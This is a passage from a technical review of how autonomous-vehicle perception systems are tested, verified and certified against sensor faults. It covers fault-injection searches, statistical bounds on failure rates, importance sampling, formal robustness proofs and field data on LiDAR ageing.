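| Sensor turned on its mounting | 0.6 | 95 |
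| Sensor shifted on its mounting | 0.6 | 91 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10 for rain, 23 for snow | 86 |
| Strong light | 28 | 66 |

Even the least harmful LiDAR fault, noise from a faulty circuit, caused more violations (51) than the most harmful camera fault, a broken lens (34). Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo measures distance with LiDAR and uses the camera mainly to identify objects. A system that measured distance with two cameras would probably produce very different results, so these findings are no reason to leave camera misalignment out of another system's catalogue.

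Incorrect colour balance in the camera did harm only at traffic lights, so a test on roads without them would have missed the problem. When the image had a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. When the tint was yellowish, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on.

The effects of compound faults were less predictable. Strong light on both sensors greatly increased the number of violations, because neither sensor could make up for the other. But rain on both caused about 39 violations, fewer than the 86 caused by rain, snow or mud on the LiDAR alone. This may be because the LiDAR entry also covers snow and mud. Even so, estimating the harm of a compound fault from the results for its parts would be risky.

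To test whether the genetic search helped, Tian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling of the parameters, using the same scenes and number of instances. Random sampling also exposed every type of LiDAR fault, but it found far fewer violations and missed some harmful camera faults.

Tian and colleagues also ran their genetic search on corruption formulas from an existing benchmark. Overexposure caused 28 violations with their own formula and 10 with the benchmark's formula for increased brightness. Misalignment caused 96 with their formula and 53 with the benchmark's. Since the search was the same, the differences must come from the formulas and their parameter ranges. Two catalogues that both list "overexposure" can therefore describe quite different tests.

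How to interpret the high LiDAR counts also depends on the ranges, because a search allowed to turn the LiDAR far enough will almost always find a dangerous angle. Tian and colleagues accept that the ranges could affect their results, but say that FADE guarantees a thorough exploration whatever the ranges are. This claim is too strong. A genetic search can settle on four mediocre instances and stop, so finding no violation is weak evidence that none exists.

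### Reproducing the violations on a real vehicle

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on the lens, turned or moved the LiDAR by hand, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. For each fault, they tried ten violations from the simulations and repeated the selection five times.

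On average, they reproduced 60% of the violations with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 80% with a shifted LiDAR, 82% with a turned LiDAR and 92% with strong light. In the worst rounds for the covered lens and the confetti, they reproduced five out of ten violations.

These are good results for a simulation, but the selection of faults was one-sided. Tian and colleagues chose faults that had done a lot of harm in simulation and wouldn't damage the equipment. They did not put a slightly misaligned camera on the vehicle to see whether it was as harmless as in simulation, which is the test someone needs when deciding which faults to leave out of a catalogue.

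### Predicting dangerous faults before running them

A search spends most of its time on simulation, so researchers have tried to predict which faults are worth simulating. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a program called DriveFI. They defined a car's safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. They looked for faults that turn a positive δ into zero or less. Like FADE, then, DriveFI requires the situation to be safe before the fault.

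Jha and colleagues predict δ after a fault using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each quantity in the driving system depends on others. They trained it on simulated drives with and without faults. For every moment of a fault-free drive, DriveFI sets one quantity to a wrong value, such as full throttle, and uses the network to estimate the car's speed and direction one step later. A simple model of the car's motion then gives the new stopping distance. DriveFI simulates only the faults predicted to eliminate the margin.

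Jha and colleagues listed 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. Their tool, DriveFI, picked out 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of these were hazardous in simulation. The hazardous faults occurred in only 68 of 7,200 moments.

One example shows why the timing of a fault matters so much. A car was accelerating on a motorway when another vehicle moved into its lane, cutting its margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collided. With the earlier 20-metre margin, the same brief fault might have had no effect. A catalogue entry that lists a fault only as "transient" lets the tester inject it at a harmless moment.

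DriveFI's method is worth borrowing from, but its list of faults is of little use for a sensor catalogue. Most of its faults corrupt calculations or the outputs of software modules, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than raw sensor data. Its one-step lookahead would also make it poorly suited to calibration drift, which may need many steps to cause harm.

### Newer ways of choosing the next fault

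Some recent work trains a neural network to choose the faults. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025), automated vehicles learn to merge onto a motorway while an adversarial network sets how much their observations are distorted. With random distortions, the vehicles might train mostly on minor faults and remain vulnerable to critical ones. The network controls only the size of the error, and which vehicle misjudges which neighbour is random. A tester could use the same method on a finished system, but should train a new adversary because the vehicles have already trained against the old one.

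*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a research roadmap for automotive chips, proposes a program that learns which fault to inject next. The program is rewarded for increasing diagnostic coverage relative to the resources each injection uses. This could reduce the resources needed to test a long list of faults, but the program would get no reward for detecting that the list is incomplete.

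*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to write the tests. An engineer supplies an ordinary driving scene and the type, starting time and severity of a fault, and the model writes a program that runs the scene with that fault. The driving software runs on its real onboard computer, connected to a simulator, so the results include hardware delays.

While developing the model, Yuan and Kurdahi compared its test runs with runs engineers had prepared by hand. If the scene had changed too much or the fault had no effect on safety, they had the model correct the test. They then trained it on the corrected tests. On 200 new combinations of scene and fault, about 89% of the model's tests for one driving system compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a language model without this training. They estimate the model makes preparing such tests 72 times faster.

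Requiring a fault to have an effect helps expose weaknesses, but it creates two problems for a catalogue. When a fault has no effect, one possible correction is to make it more severe, which could push it beyond the declared range. A test also counts as defective if the system tolerates the fault well.

When the camera lost 10% of its frames, the car completed 55% of its overtaking manoeuvres in the hand-prepared tests and 62% in the generated ones. With a pass threshold of 60%, the car would fail the hand-prepared tests and pass the generated ones.

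### Covering arrays

Software testers often deal with large numbers of combinations by making sure that every small combination occurs at least once. A covering array for pairs is a set of tests in which any two options appear in all four settings: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Three faults can be on or off in eight ways, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
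|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on |

Ten tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two faults out of 85. The tester leaves every fault off in one test and switches each fault on in five of the other nine, choosing a different five for each fault. There are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine, which is more than the 85 needed. Any two faults are on together at least once, because two groups of five must overlap when there are only nine tests. Each fault is also on at least once without the other, because the groups differ.

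These ten tests are almost useless for sensor faults. The nine faulty tests have an average of 47 faults on at once, so any system would fail them, and nobody could tell which faults were responsible. Faults would also mask one another. If two kinds of blur are on together in only one test, and the camera is dead in that test, the pair counts as covered but has not been tested. The method works better for software settings, because every setting always has some value and most combinations are meant to work.

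If the tester allows at most two faults at a time, each test can cover only one pair of active faults, and the total returns to 3,570 tests.

A compromise is to allow at most one fault per sensor in each test. Of the 85 routines, 38 are for the camera, 24 for the LiDAR and 23 for the radar, so the sensors have 39, 25 and 24 states when "healthy" is included. A covering array for these states needs 39 × 25 = 975 tests and includes all 2,338 pairs of faults on different sensors. No test contains more than three faults, so when a test fails, repeating it a few times with a different fault removed each time will usually identify the cause. Pairs of faults on the same sensor, such as a crack with condensation, still need separate tests.

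Covering arrays also treat every combination as equally worth testing. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a related measure, k-projection coverage, to find combinations of conditions that are missing from a test set. These may include sunshine, snow and a rainbow together, so they advise filtering the combinations by how likely they are and how hard they would be to obtain. Fault pairs need the same filter, which requires some idea of how often the faults occur.

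### The number of runs needed to bound a failure rate

In FADE's simulations, a broken lens caused violations in 34 of 100 scenes. This result doesn't estimate the chance that a car with a broken lens will commit a violation, because the search selected cracks for the harm they did. To estimate that chance, a tester has to draw faults at random from a stated distribution.

Suppose the system fails in a share p of such runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be at most 5% for a system that is too unreliable to accept:

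(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs without a failure. For small p, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p, so showing that the system fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs.

The result is usually stated as "a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence". Strictly, this means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier submits ten systems that each have a 1% failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The count must also restart after a repair. A developer who sees a failure in run 200, retrains the network and continues from run 201 has not completed 299 runs with either version. A tester who wants to tolerate one failure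 must decide this beforehand and plan 473 runs.

It is easy to mistake correlated test samples for independent ones. For example, 300 consecutive frames from one drive with a dirty lens are much closer to one independent run than to 300.

Random runs can also show that a fault does harm without pairing each faulty run with a fault-free one. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* tests a car at a junction without traffic lights, comparing 8,695 fault-free runs with 9,661 in which its control software received false information about its surroundings. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, delays and angular drift all raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not produce a statistically significant increase in collisions. Recording the smallest distance to other vehicles as well as collisions can therefore reveal harm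 that a collision count misses.

### What a failure-free sample leaves open

The 299-run bound holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the faults. If some faults are up to 20 times as common on the road as in the test, the failure rate on the road could be up to 20 times as high, and a bound of 1% becomes 20%. Testers need field records to find out how common faults are on the road.

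In the DriveFI study, Jha and colleagues also ran 5,000 random injections over several weeks and found no safety hazard. By the formula above, that puts an upper bound of about 0.06% on the hazard rate. Yet their list of 98,400 faults contained at least 460 hazardous ones, or 0.47%, and 5,000 uniform random draws from that list should have found about 23 of them. The random campaign must have drawn from a different mixture of faults, which included flipped bits in the graphics processor that mostly had no effect on the driving. Both rates can therefore be correct, but neither can be used to estimate the other.

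Deliberately difficult test data has the opposite effect. Sahu and Carlan want new test cases to lower the measured performance, because a drop shows that the cases have exposed weaknesses. The resulting rate of missed stop signs is a poor guide to the rate on an ordinary day.

Sampling can also miss a rare combination of faults that always causes a failure. If a system tolerates every pair of the 85 faults except one, which always makes it crash, 299 runs with randomly chosen pairs have a 92% chance of missing that pair. The bound on the failure rate would still be valid, since the rate over all pairs is only 0.03%, but a worst-case certificate would be false. A search might well have found the pair.

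### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling wastes most of its runs if the dangerous faults are rare. Suppose a severe fault occurs in one drive in 10,000 and the system fails in 20% of those drives. These failures occur in one drive in 50,000, so a million random runs would produce about 20.

Importance sampling makes the severe fault much more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. If D is the distribution of faults in real use and Q is the one used for the test, the estimated failure rate is

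p̂ = (1/n) Σ fᵢ · D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the fault in run i, and fᵢ is 1 if the system failed and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts for less if the test made its fault more common than it really is.

In the example, the tester could run 2,000 tests and inject the severe fault in half of them. About 200 of those 1,000 runs would fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0002 / 2,000, which is again one in 50,000. Its typical error is about 7%, compared with 22% for the million ordinary runs.

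The small number of runs is slightly misleading. The other 1,000 tests had no severe fault, and even if all of them succeeded, they show only that the failure rate in ordinary drives is below about 0.3%. That upper bound is 150 times the failure rate from the severe fault. Importance sampling makes the estimate more precise only in the part of the fault space where it concentrates the tests.

It also needs D. If the severe fault really occurs in one drive in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and extra runs will not reveal the mistake. If Q gives a fault zero probability, the estimate will omit every failure from that fault.

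A search like FADE's can help the tester choose Q by showing which cracks or angles are dangerous. The tester must then draw new instances from Q instead of reusing the ones the search found. A genetic search produces instances through many rounds of selection, so nobody can work out how likely it was to produce a particular crack, and the tester needs that probability to calculate the crack's weight in the formula.

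## Mathematical guarantees over a declared set of faults

Searching and sampling leave gaps between the inputs tested. A tester who turns a LiDAR by 0.2° and then by 0.3° can't be certain how the system behaves at 0.25°. A proof can cover every angle in a range. The engineer must describe the faulty inputs as a mathematical set and then show that the output stays acceptable for every input in that set. This is possible for some fault classes and very hard for others.

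### Norm balls and the brightness example

Much of the research on such proofs began with deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to mislead a network. The usual set is therefore a norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance (the radius) of a clean one. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest single change.

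A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). If a wrong exposure setting raises each value by 0.1, the L2 distance is

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39

The picture looks paler but remains perfectly legible. Certified L2 radii for photographs are usually in the low single digits.

A better proof technique would not solve this problem. Suppose a grey patch of 20 × 40 pixels covers a pedestrian and changes each of the 2,400 colour values in that area by 0.3. The L2 distance between the original and patched images is 0.3 × √2,400, or about 15. A ball with a radius of 39 around the original image therefore contains images in which nobody could see the pedestrian, so no detector could find the pedestrian in every image in the ball.

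The brightening has an L∞ distance of only 0.1, but the L∞ ball of that radius also contains every image in which each value moves up or down independently by up to 0.1. If a pedestrian at dusk is brighter than the background by less than 0.2, some image in the ball hides her completely.

Norm balls suit simpler inputs better. If each of 33 sensor readings from a chemical plant can be wrong by up to its rated error, independently of the others, the possible inputs form an L∞ ball once the readings are on a common scale.

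### Sets described by a physical parameter

For brightness, a much smaller set is enough:

{x + θ : 0 ≤ θ ≤ 0.1}

This set is a line segment that contains only the brightened pictures, apart from a correction for values clipped at 1. More generally, the set is {T(x, θ) : a ≤ θ ≤ b}, where T is the catalogue entry's transformation and a to b is its severity range. The parameter θ could be the width of a blur or the angle of a rotation.

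Camera displacement is harder because a camera that moves 5 centimetres sideways captures surfaces that were hidden before. The engineer can't calculate the faulty image from the healthy one alone and also needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of an annual contest between verification programs, cites several papers on camera motion.

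### Bound propagation

One way to certify an interval is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Consider a tiny detector with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 + θ and x₂ = 0.2 + θ, where θ is the added brightness and lies between 0 and 0.1. It reports a pedestrian if the score

x₁ − x₂ − 0.35

is positive. If the program treats the pixels separately, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.3, so the score lies somewhere between −0.05 and 0.15. The proof fails. If the program keeps track of θ, the brightness cancels out, the score is always 0.05, and the proof succeeds.

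Real networks also contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. When a unit's input range includes both negative and positive values, the program typically encloses the bend in the unit's response between two straight lines, which makes the bounds looser. It can tighten them by splitting the brightness interval into smaller pieces and attempting a separate proof for each. If a proof fails for one piece, the detector may still work there, because the bounds may have been too loose. The engineer can test that piece directly.

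*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) uses a program called Marabou to verify networks used in a space application. The networks are part of a larger algorithm whose designers had not planned for formal verification, and according to the paper, verifying the whole algorithm is not currently possible. A sensor fault passes through the whole algorithm, so verifying the networks supports only part of what a catalogue entry requires.

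### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with large networks because it needs only their outputs. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. If a fraction p of the noisy copies of a clean image get the correct answer, then for an image at L2 distance r from it the fraction is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct answer keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the certified radius is 0.58.

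This formula shows why a radius of 39 is impractical. Even if the model gave the correct answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the tester could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 39 would therefore require σ to exceed 10, while the whole range from black to white is only 1.

The engineer can cover the brightness interval with many small balls instead of one large one. Two images that differ in brightness by 0.0015 are 0.58 apart, so about 35 levels spaced 0.003 apart cover the interval from 0 to 0.1. If at least 99% of the noisy copies get the correct answer at each level, the smoothed detector is correct at every brightness in between.

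Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extended this approach to systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. They note that rotations and shifts move the data too far for ordinary norm-ball certificates. Their method adds noise of a different strength to each sensor and uses the median of the outputs. To certify an interval of angles, they look at a lower percentile at each angle on a grid:

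q = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

Here σₓ and σₚ are the noise levels for the image and the point cloud. Mₓ is the largest L2 distance from any image in the interval to the nearest image on the grid, and Mₚ is the same for the point cloud. If Mₓ is 0.6σₓ and Mₚ is 0.8σₚ, the square root is 1 and q is 16%. Then, if the 16th percentile of the detector's confidence is at least 0.8 at every grid angle, the median confidence is at least 0.8 at every angle in the interval.

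In the CARLA simulator, with rotation, their certified detection accuracy reached 100%. On a stricter criterion, how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, the best result was 53.23%. The paper's introduction gives the improvement over single-sensor detectors as 25.19% for detection and 53.23% for overlap, but the abstract gives the largest improvement as 48.39%, so the exact advantage of combining sensors is uncertain.

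These results do not yet certify a system against a misaligned sensor, because Huang and colleagues rotated and shifted the car in front, which changes only the part of the data that shows that car. Their proof also assumes that the distortion within each small grid step is never greater than at the ends of the step, which they checked only by experiment.

They say the method extends to other transformations with a fixed formula, and LiDAR misalignment has one. If the camera has no fault, Mₓ is zero and only the LiDAR term remains. Suppose the LiDAR records 20,000 points at a typical distance of 20 metres, and σₚ is 0.2 metres. To keep neighbouring grid positions within 0.2 metres in L2 distance, the angles must be about 0.004° apart, so the range from −1° to +1° needs about 500 angles. With 1,000 noisy copies for each angle, one scene takes half a million runs. That is a lot of computation,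 but it is possible for a few hundred scenes.

Combining sensors also may not always help. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of five camera-radar designs under eight camera and three radar disturbances. Even moderate camera disturbances caused severe performance losses, because the designs relied mostly on the camera. Although these were experiments rather than proofs, they suggest that certificates for one combination of sensors can't be carried over to another.

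### Matching methods to fault classes

| Fault class | Declared set | Way to cover the whole set | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Finite list of masks | Run every mask | Gaps that start and stop |
| Occlusion | One patch of limited size, anywhere in the image | Try every position, or count votes | Several separate patches |
| Noise | Each value within a fixed limit | Bound propagation | Normal noise has no limit |
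| Brightness or blur | Interval of one parameter | Bound propagation, or smoothing on a grid | An inaccurate formula for the fault |
| Calibration drift | Intervals of rotation and shift | Smoothing on a grid | Many grid points |

Dropout is the easiest class. If a system has ten sensors and at most three are missing, there are

1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176

masks. An engineer can run all 176 on each test input, and the result is exact for that input. Each missing sensor may deliver either zeros or its last healthy reading, which raises the number to 1,161, still a small job for a computer.

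Including the timing of faults greatly increases the number of cases. In a window of 20 time steps, a sensor can have one unbroken gap in 210 different ways. If up to three of the ten sensors each have such a gap, there are about 1.1 billion cases. The catalogue can cover only some of these, for example gaps that start together, but it must then include a justification for the restriction.

*Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) tests all 15 non-empty combinations of four inputs, so it leaves no combination of whole missing sensors untested. It reports averages over a dataset and contains no proof for individual images. The benchmark also sets a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to zero. These patterns are far too numerous to list, so it tests only a sample of them.

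*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) offers a different guarantee for missing sensors. The model returns a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or post", which should contain the true one in at least a chosen share of cases, say 95%. Moayedikia sorts labelled examples by which sensors are present and calculates a separate threshold for each combination, so the guarantee holds for each combination, not just on average over all of them.

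The guarantee is still an average over scenes, and it requires the labelled examples to resemble the cases in service. Examples from dry days when someone unplugged the camera don't meet this requirement if the camera in service fails in heavy rain. With fewer than 19 examples of a combination, the model can meet a 95% guarantee only by returning every possible answer.

For occlusion, suppose a square patch of 32 × 32 pixels may lie anywhere in a 224 × 224 image, which gives 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. If the patch is always black, a computer can test them all. If the patch may look like anything, testing every position isn't enough, but a voting method can help. A network separately classifies 224 vertical bands of the image, each 19 pixels wide, and the class with the most votes wins. (Bands that would run over the edge continue on the other side.) The patch can touch at most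 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. Switching one band's vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so no patch of this size can overturn a lead of more than 100 votes.

The guarantee covers a splash of mud of any shape and colour if it fits inside the square. It doesn't cover three small splashes with the same total area, because together they can touch more bands. The method reduces accuracy, since a band 19 pixels wide often shows too little of a pedestrian for the model to recognise her.

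A proof for normally distributed noise needs a cut-off, and the alternative is to estimate the failure rate from repeated runs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies a statistical approach to large networks that label every pixel, and evaluates it on 200 test images.

### Certified returns for policies that act over time

A robot or car makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each affects what its sensors measure next. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The total reward from one run, or episode, is called the return. A certificate for a policy is usually a lower limit on its average return when the observations are wrong.

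Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, give all the errors in an episode a single budget:

√(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_{T−1}‖²) ≤ τ

where δₜ is the error in the observation at step t and T is the number of steps. An attacker can spend the whole budget at one step or spread it over the episode. The certificate takes four steps:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation and run many episodes, 10,000 in their experiments.
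2. For each return C that occurred, calculate a cautious estimate P(C) of the chance that an episode earns at least C.
3. Reduce each of these chances to Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(C)) − τ/σ), which is the lowest it can be with errors inside the budget.
4. Add up the reduced chances, each multiplied by the difference between C and the next lower return (or zero for the lowest).

Suppose σ is 0.2 and a policy earns at least 150 points in 95% of the noisy episodes. With a budget of 0.2, it still does so in at least 74% of episodes. With a budget of 0.4, the guaranteed share is only 36%. More noise would slow the decline, but it also makes the task harder, so the return starts lower.

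CAMP is a training method that reduces this loss. It widens the gap between the values the policy gives to its best and second-best actions, so an observation error is less likely to change the choice. A second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the values realistic. Wang and colleagues tested CAMP on balancing a pole on a cart, simulated motorway driving and three Atari games. In one version of the pole task, it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0 compared with ordinary training on noisy observations. Improvements in the Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most tasks.

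The certified returns still fell towards zero as the budget grew. When Wang and colleagues attacked the policies directly, the returns were higher than the certified values, as expected of a lower limit. They add that their attacks were not the strongest possible, because the attacks used the budget from the first step instead of saving it for when errors do most harm.

For a safety claim, the bigger weakness is that the certificate concerns an average. A driving policy could have a good certified return and still crash in one episode out of 50. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, partly address this by replacing the average with

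(1/β) ln E[exp(β × return)], with β below 0

where E is the average over episodes. This is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times its variance, so bad episodes count for more than good ones.

They found that policies trained to avoid risk generally had better certificates, even when judged by the plain average. One task, deciding when to maintain a machine whose wear reading may be wrong, shows why. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a worn machine is still likely to be repaired when the reading is too low. But too much caution made the certificates worse. In the moon-landing task, the certificates improved as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8.

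### Persistent faults use up the budget

A single budget for the whole episode treats brief and persistent faults very differently. Suppose one reading is wrong by a constant 0.05 for 1,000 steps. The L2 norm of the error is

0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.58

If the same error lasts for ten steps, the norm is only 0.16. A certificate with a radius of 1 would cover the constant error for at most 400 steps. Li and colleagues computed certificates only for budgets up to 1, so none of them covers this small bias. They also use the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the errors. Under that norm, the bias reaches a budget of 1 after 20 steps.

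Li and colleagues' derivation is also weak for persistent faults because it assumes that the error occurs only at the first step. They justify this by saying that the first error affects everything that follows. For the plain average and the L2 norm, they cite earlier work showing that the worst attacker can be reduced to one who acts only at the start. They assume the same for their risk-averse measure, but a certificate against a biased sensor should not depend on this assumption without a proof.

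A constant bias has only one parameter, however, so an engineer could treat it like brightness. For biases between −0.05 and 0.05, a grid of 11 values spaced 0.01 apart puts every bias within 0.005 of a grid value. Over 1,000 steps, the remaining error has an L2 norm of at most 0.16 instead of 1.58. If the earlier policy with σ = 0.2 earns 150 points in 95% of the noisy episodes at each of the 11 values, it earns them in at least 80% of episodes at every bias in between. With a single budget of 1.58, the guaranteed share would be practically zero. Neither paper tries this, and it would cover only a bias that stays constant through the episode. A bias that can begin at any moment needs a second parameter for its starting time.

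Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, prove safety in another way, by letting the policy for a hovering quadcopter choose only among 81 controllers. They show that each controller keeps the aircraft's tracking error within set limits, however often the policy switches between them, so the proof holds whatever the policy has learned.

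This proof assumes an exact model of the aircraft and immediate, correct measurements, so it covers no sensor faults. Tsai and colleagues tested those separately in simulation. Every flight with the 81 controllers stayed safe with sensor noise or with a 60-millisecond delay. With the same delay, a policy that chose from a set of controllers that lacked the common proof was safe in only 2% of flights. At 100 milliseconds, every policy failed. A catalogue entry for this aircraft could cite the proof for the fault-free case, but its delay limit would have to come from the tests.

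### Limits of a proof

A proof of robustness to blur covers only the blur that its formula describes. If water on the lens smears the picture in a way the formula does not reproduce, that fault lies outside the certified set, even if a person would call it blur. The proof also does not cover fault classes that nobody listed. An engineer who certifies a system against blur, brightness changes and rotation gets no warning that condensation inside the lens is missing from the catalogue.

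Most of these proofs also apply only around particular inputs. A verification program may show that a detector is correct for every blur in the range on 480 of 500 test images. There is no proof for the other 20 images or for any scene outside the test set. As in ordinary testing, how well the 500 images represent the road depends on how they were sampled.

The certified system may also differ from the one in the car. Smoothing certifies the system with added noise, so the car has to run it with that noise. At 1,000 noisy copies per frame and ten frames a second, the network has to run 10,000 times a second. Proofs by bound propagation often assume that the network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) deals with this difference. Retraining also requires a new proof, and the result may change a lot.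 According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), certified robustness varies widely even between models that differ only in their random seed.

A proof also does not amount to certification in the narrower, third-party sense that Winter and colleagues use. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) used a similar definition in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, which reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, many of them on robustness and formal verification. They concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed at the time.

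Within a listed fault class, though, a proof can cover every severity, which no number of tests can do. The worst-case certificate requires the system's performance P(k, θ) to reach the threshold at every severity θ. If a program proves that the system stays correct on 480 of 500 test images over the whole range, then P is at least 96% at every severity, including untested ones. The true minimum may be higher, because the remaining 20 images may fail at different severities or not at all.

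Suppose a detector loses a pedestrian only when the LiDAR has turned by between 0.42° and 0.47°. Tests at every tenth of a degree would miss this failure, and random sampling between −1° and +1° would find it once in 40 runs on average. An attempt to prove that the detector finds the pedestrian at every angle in that interval would fail, and splitting the interval into smaller pieces would lead the engineer to the angles where the detector fails.

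## Field records and measurements of degraded sensors

A proof can cover every angle between two limits, but testers need to know what those limits should be. They also need to know how often each fault occurs and which faults tend to occur together. This information has to come from real sensors, either aged deliberately in a laboratory or observed in use. Engineers have published some measurements of how badly sensors degrade, but much less about how often it happens.

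### Sudden failure and slow degradation in LiDAR

In *Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application* (2023), Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues at General Motors reviewed how ten parts of car LiDARs fail, and whether each fails suddenly or degrades slowly. The table summarizes their results.

| Part | Main cause | Course | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
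| Laser | Falling efficiency | Slow | Shorter range |
| Light detector | Falling efficiency, rising noise | Slow | Shorter range, false points |
| Chips | Ageing transistors | Slow or sudden | Missing frames |
| Electrical connections | Poor materials, vibration | Sudden | No data |
| Scanning mechanism | Wear | Slow | Fewer frames, narrower view |
| Lenses and mirrors | Vibration | Slow | Narrower view, missed objects |
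| Cooling | Vibration, ageing thermal paste | Slow | Shorter range, false points, shutdowns |
| Housing | Seals that leak after temperature swings | Slow | Shorter range, missed objects |
| Mounting | Vibration | Slow | Mismatch with other sensors |
| Window | Dirt, snow, sand or salt | Slow | Shorter range, blocked areas |

Sudden failures are less unusual than the table suggests. Chang and colleagues list the laser and the housing under slow degradation, but they also mention that a new laser can fail early and that a blow can crack the housing without warning. Slow degradation also varies widely in speed. Snow can cover a window during one journey, while a laser may take years to weaken, so a catalogue entry should state how long the degradation takes in minutes, months or years.

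A slow fault can cause a sudden failure. Vibration gradually loosens a connector, but the LiDAR gets full power until the contact breaks, so its data show no sign of the loosening beforehand. Ageing chips are also hard to detect because they make the LiDAR drop frames but leave the remaining point clouds looking normal. A monitor that checks only the points will miss the problem.

Vibration contributes to four of the ten failures: loose connections, shifted lenses, poor cooling and a misaligned mounting. A car driven mostly on rough roads could easily have two of these at once. Heat also links several faults, because a hot LiDAR emits less light and has a noisier detector. A catalogue entry that permits only one LiDAR fault at a time would exclude these combinations, even though each has a common cause.

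### Measurements of ageing and temperature in LiDAR

Measured rates of LiDAR ageing vary widely, partly because they depend on maintenance. *Characterizing the aerosol atmosphere above the Observatorio del Roque de los Muchachos* (2022) used seven years of data from a LiDAR at an observatory on La Palma. The LiDAR's efficiency fell by about 0.6% a year when staff had cleaned the mirror, and by as much as 40% a year when they hadn't. A 10% loss takes about 17 years at the slower rate and three months at the faster one.

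A car LiDAR has no large open mirror, so neither rate belongs in a car's fault catalogue. But the comparison suggests that an ageing rate is of little use without the cleaning schedule under which it was measured.

Some instruments also compensate for their own ageing, which makes it harder to detect from their output. In *Operational performance of the Vaisala CL61 ceilometer for atmospheric profiling*, Le, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) studied ground-based cloud LiDARs. Over three years, the laser power of most early production units fell markedly, while background noise rose. The instrument normally compensates by multiplying the weaker signal by a larger factor, but at one site this factor stopped increasing once laser power had dropped below 40%. A user who looked only at the average signal would see no problem for a long time, and then a decline. The catalogue entry for an ageing laser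 should therefore specify laser power as well as output strength, and include the extra noise.

Temperature can change a LiDAR's measurements within minutes. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) reports that the sensor's measured distance to a white wall 1.45 metres away fell by more than 5 millimetres during the first 15 minutes after a cold start, probably because a mirror deformed as it warmed up. This error hardly matters for finding pedestrians, but it returns whenever the sensor starts cold, and a workshop that lets the LiDAR warm up before checking it will miss the error.

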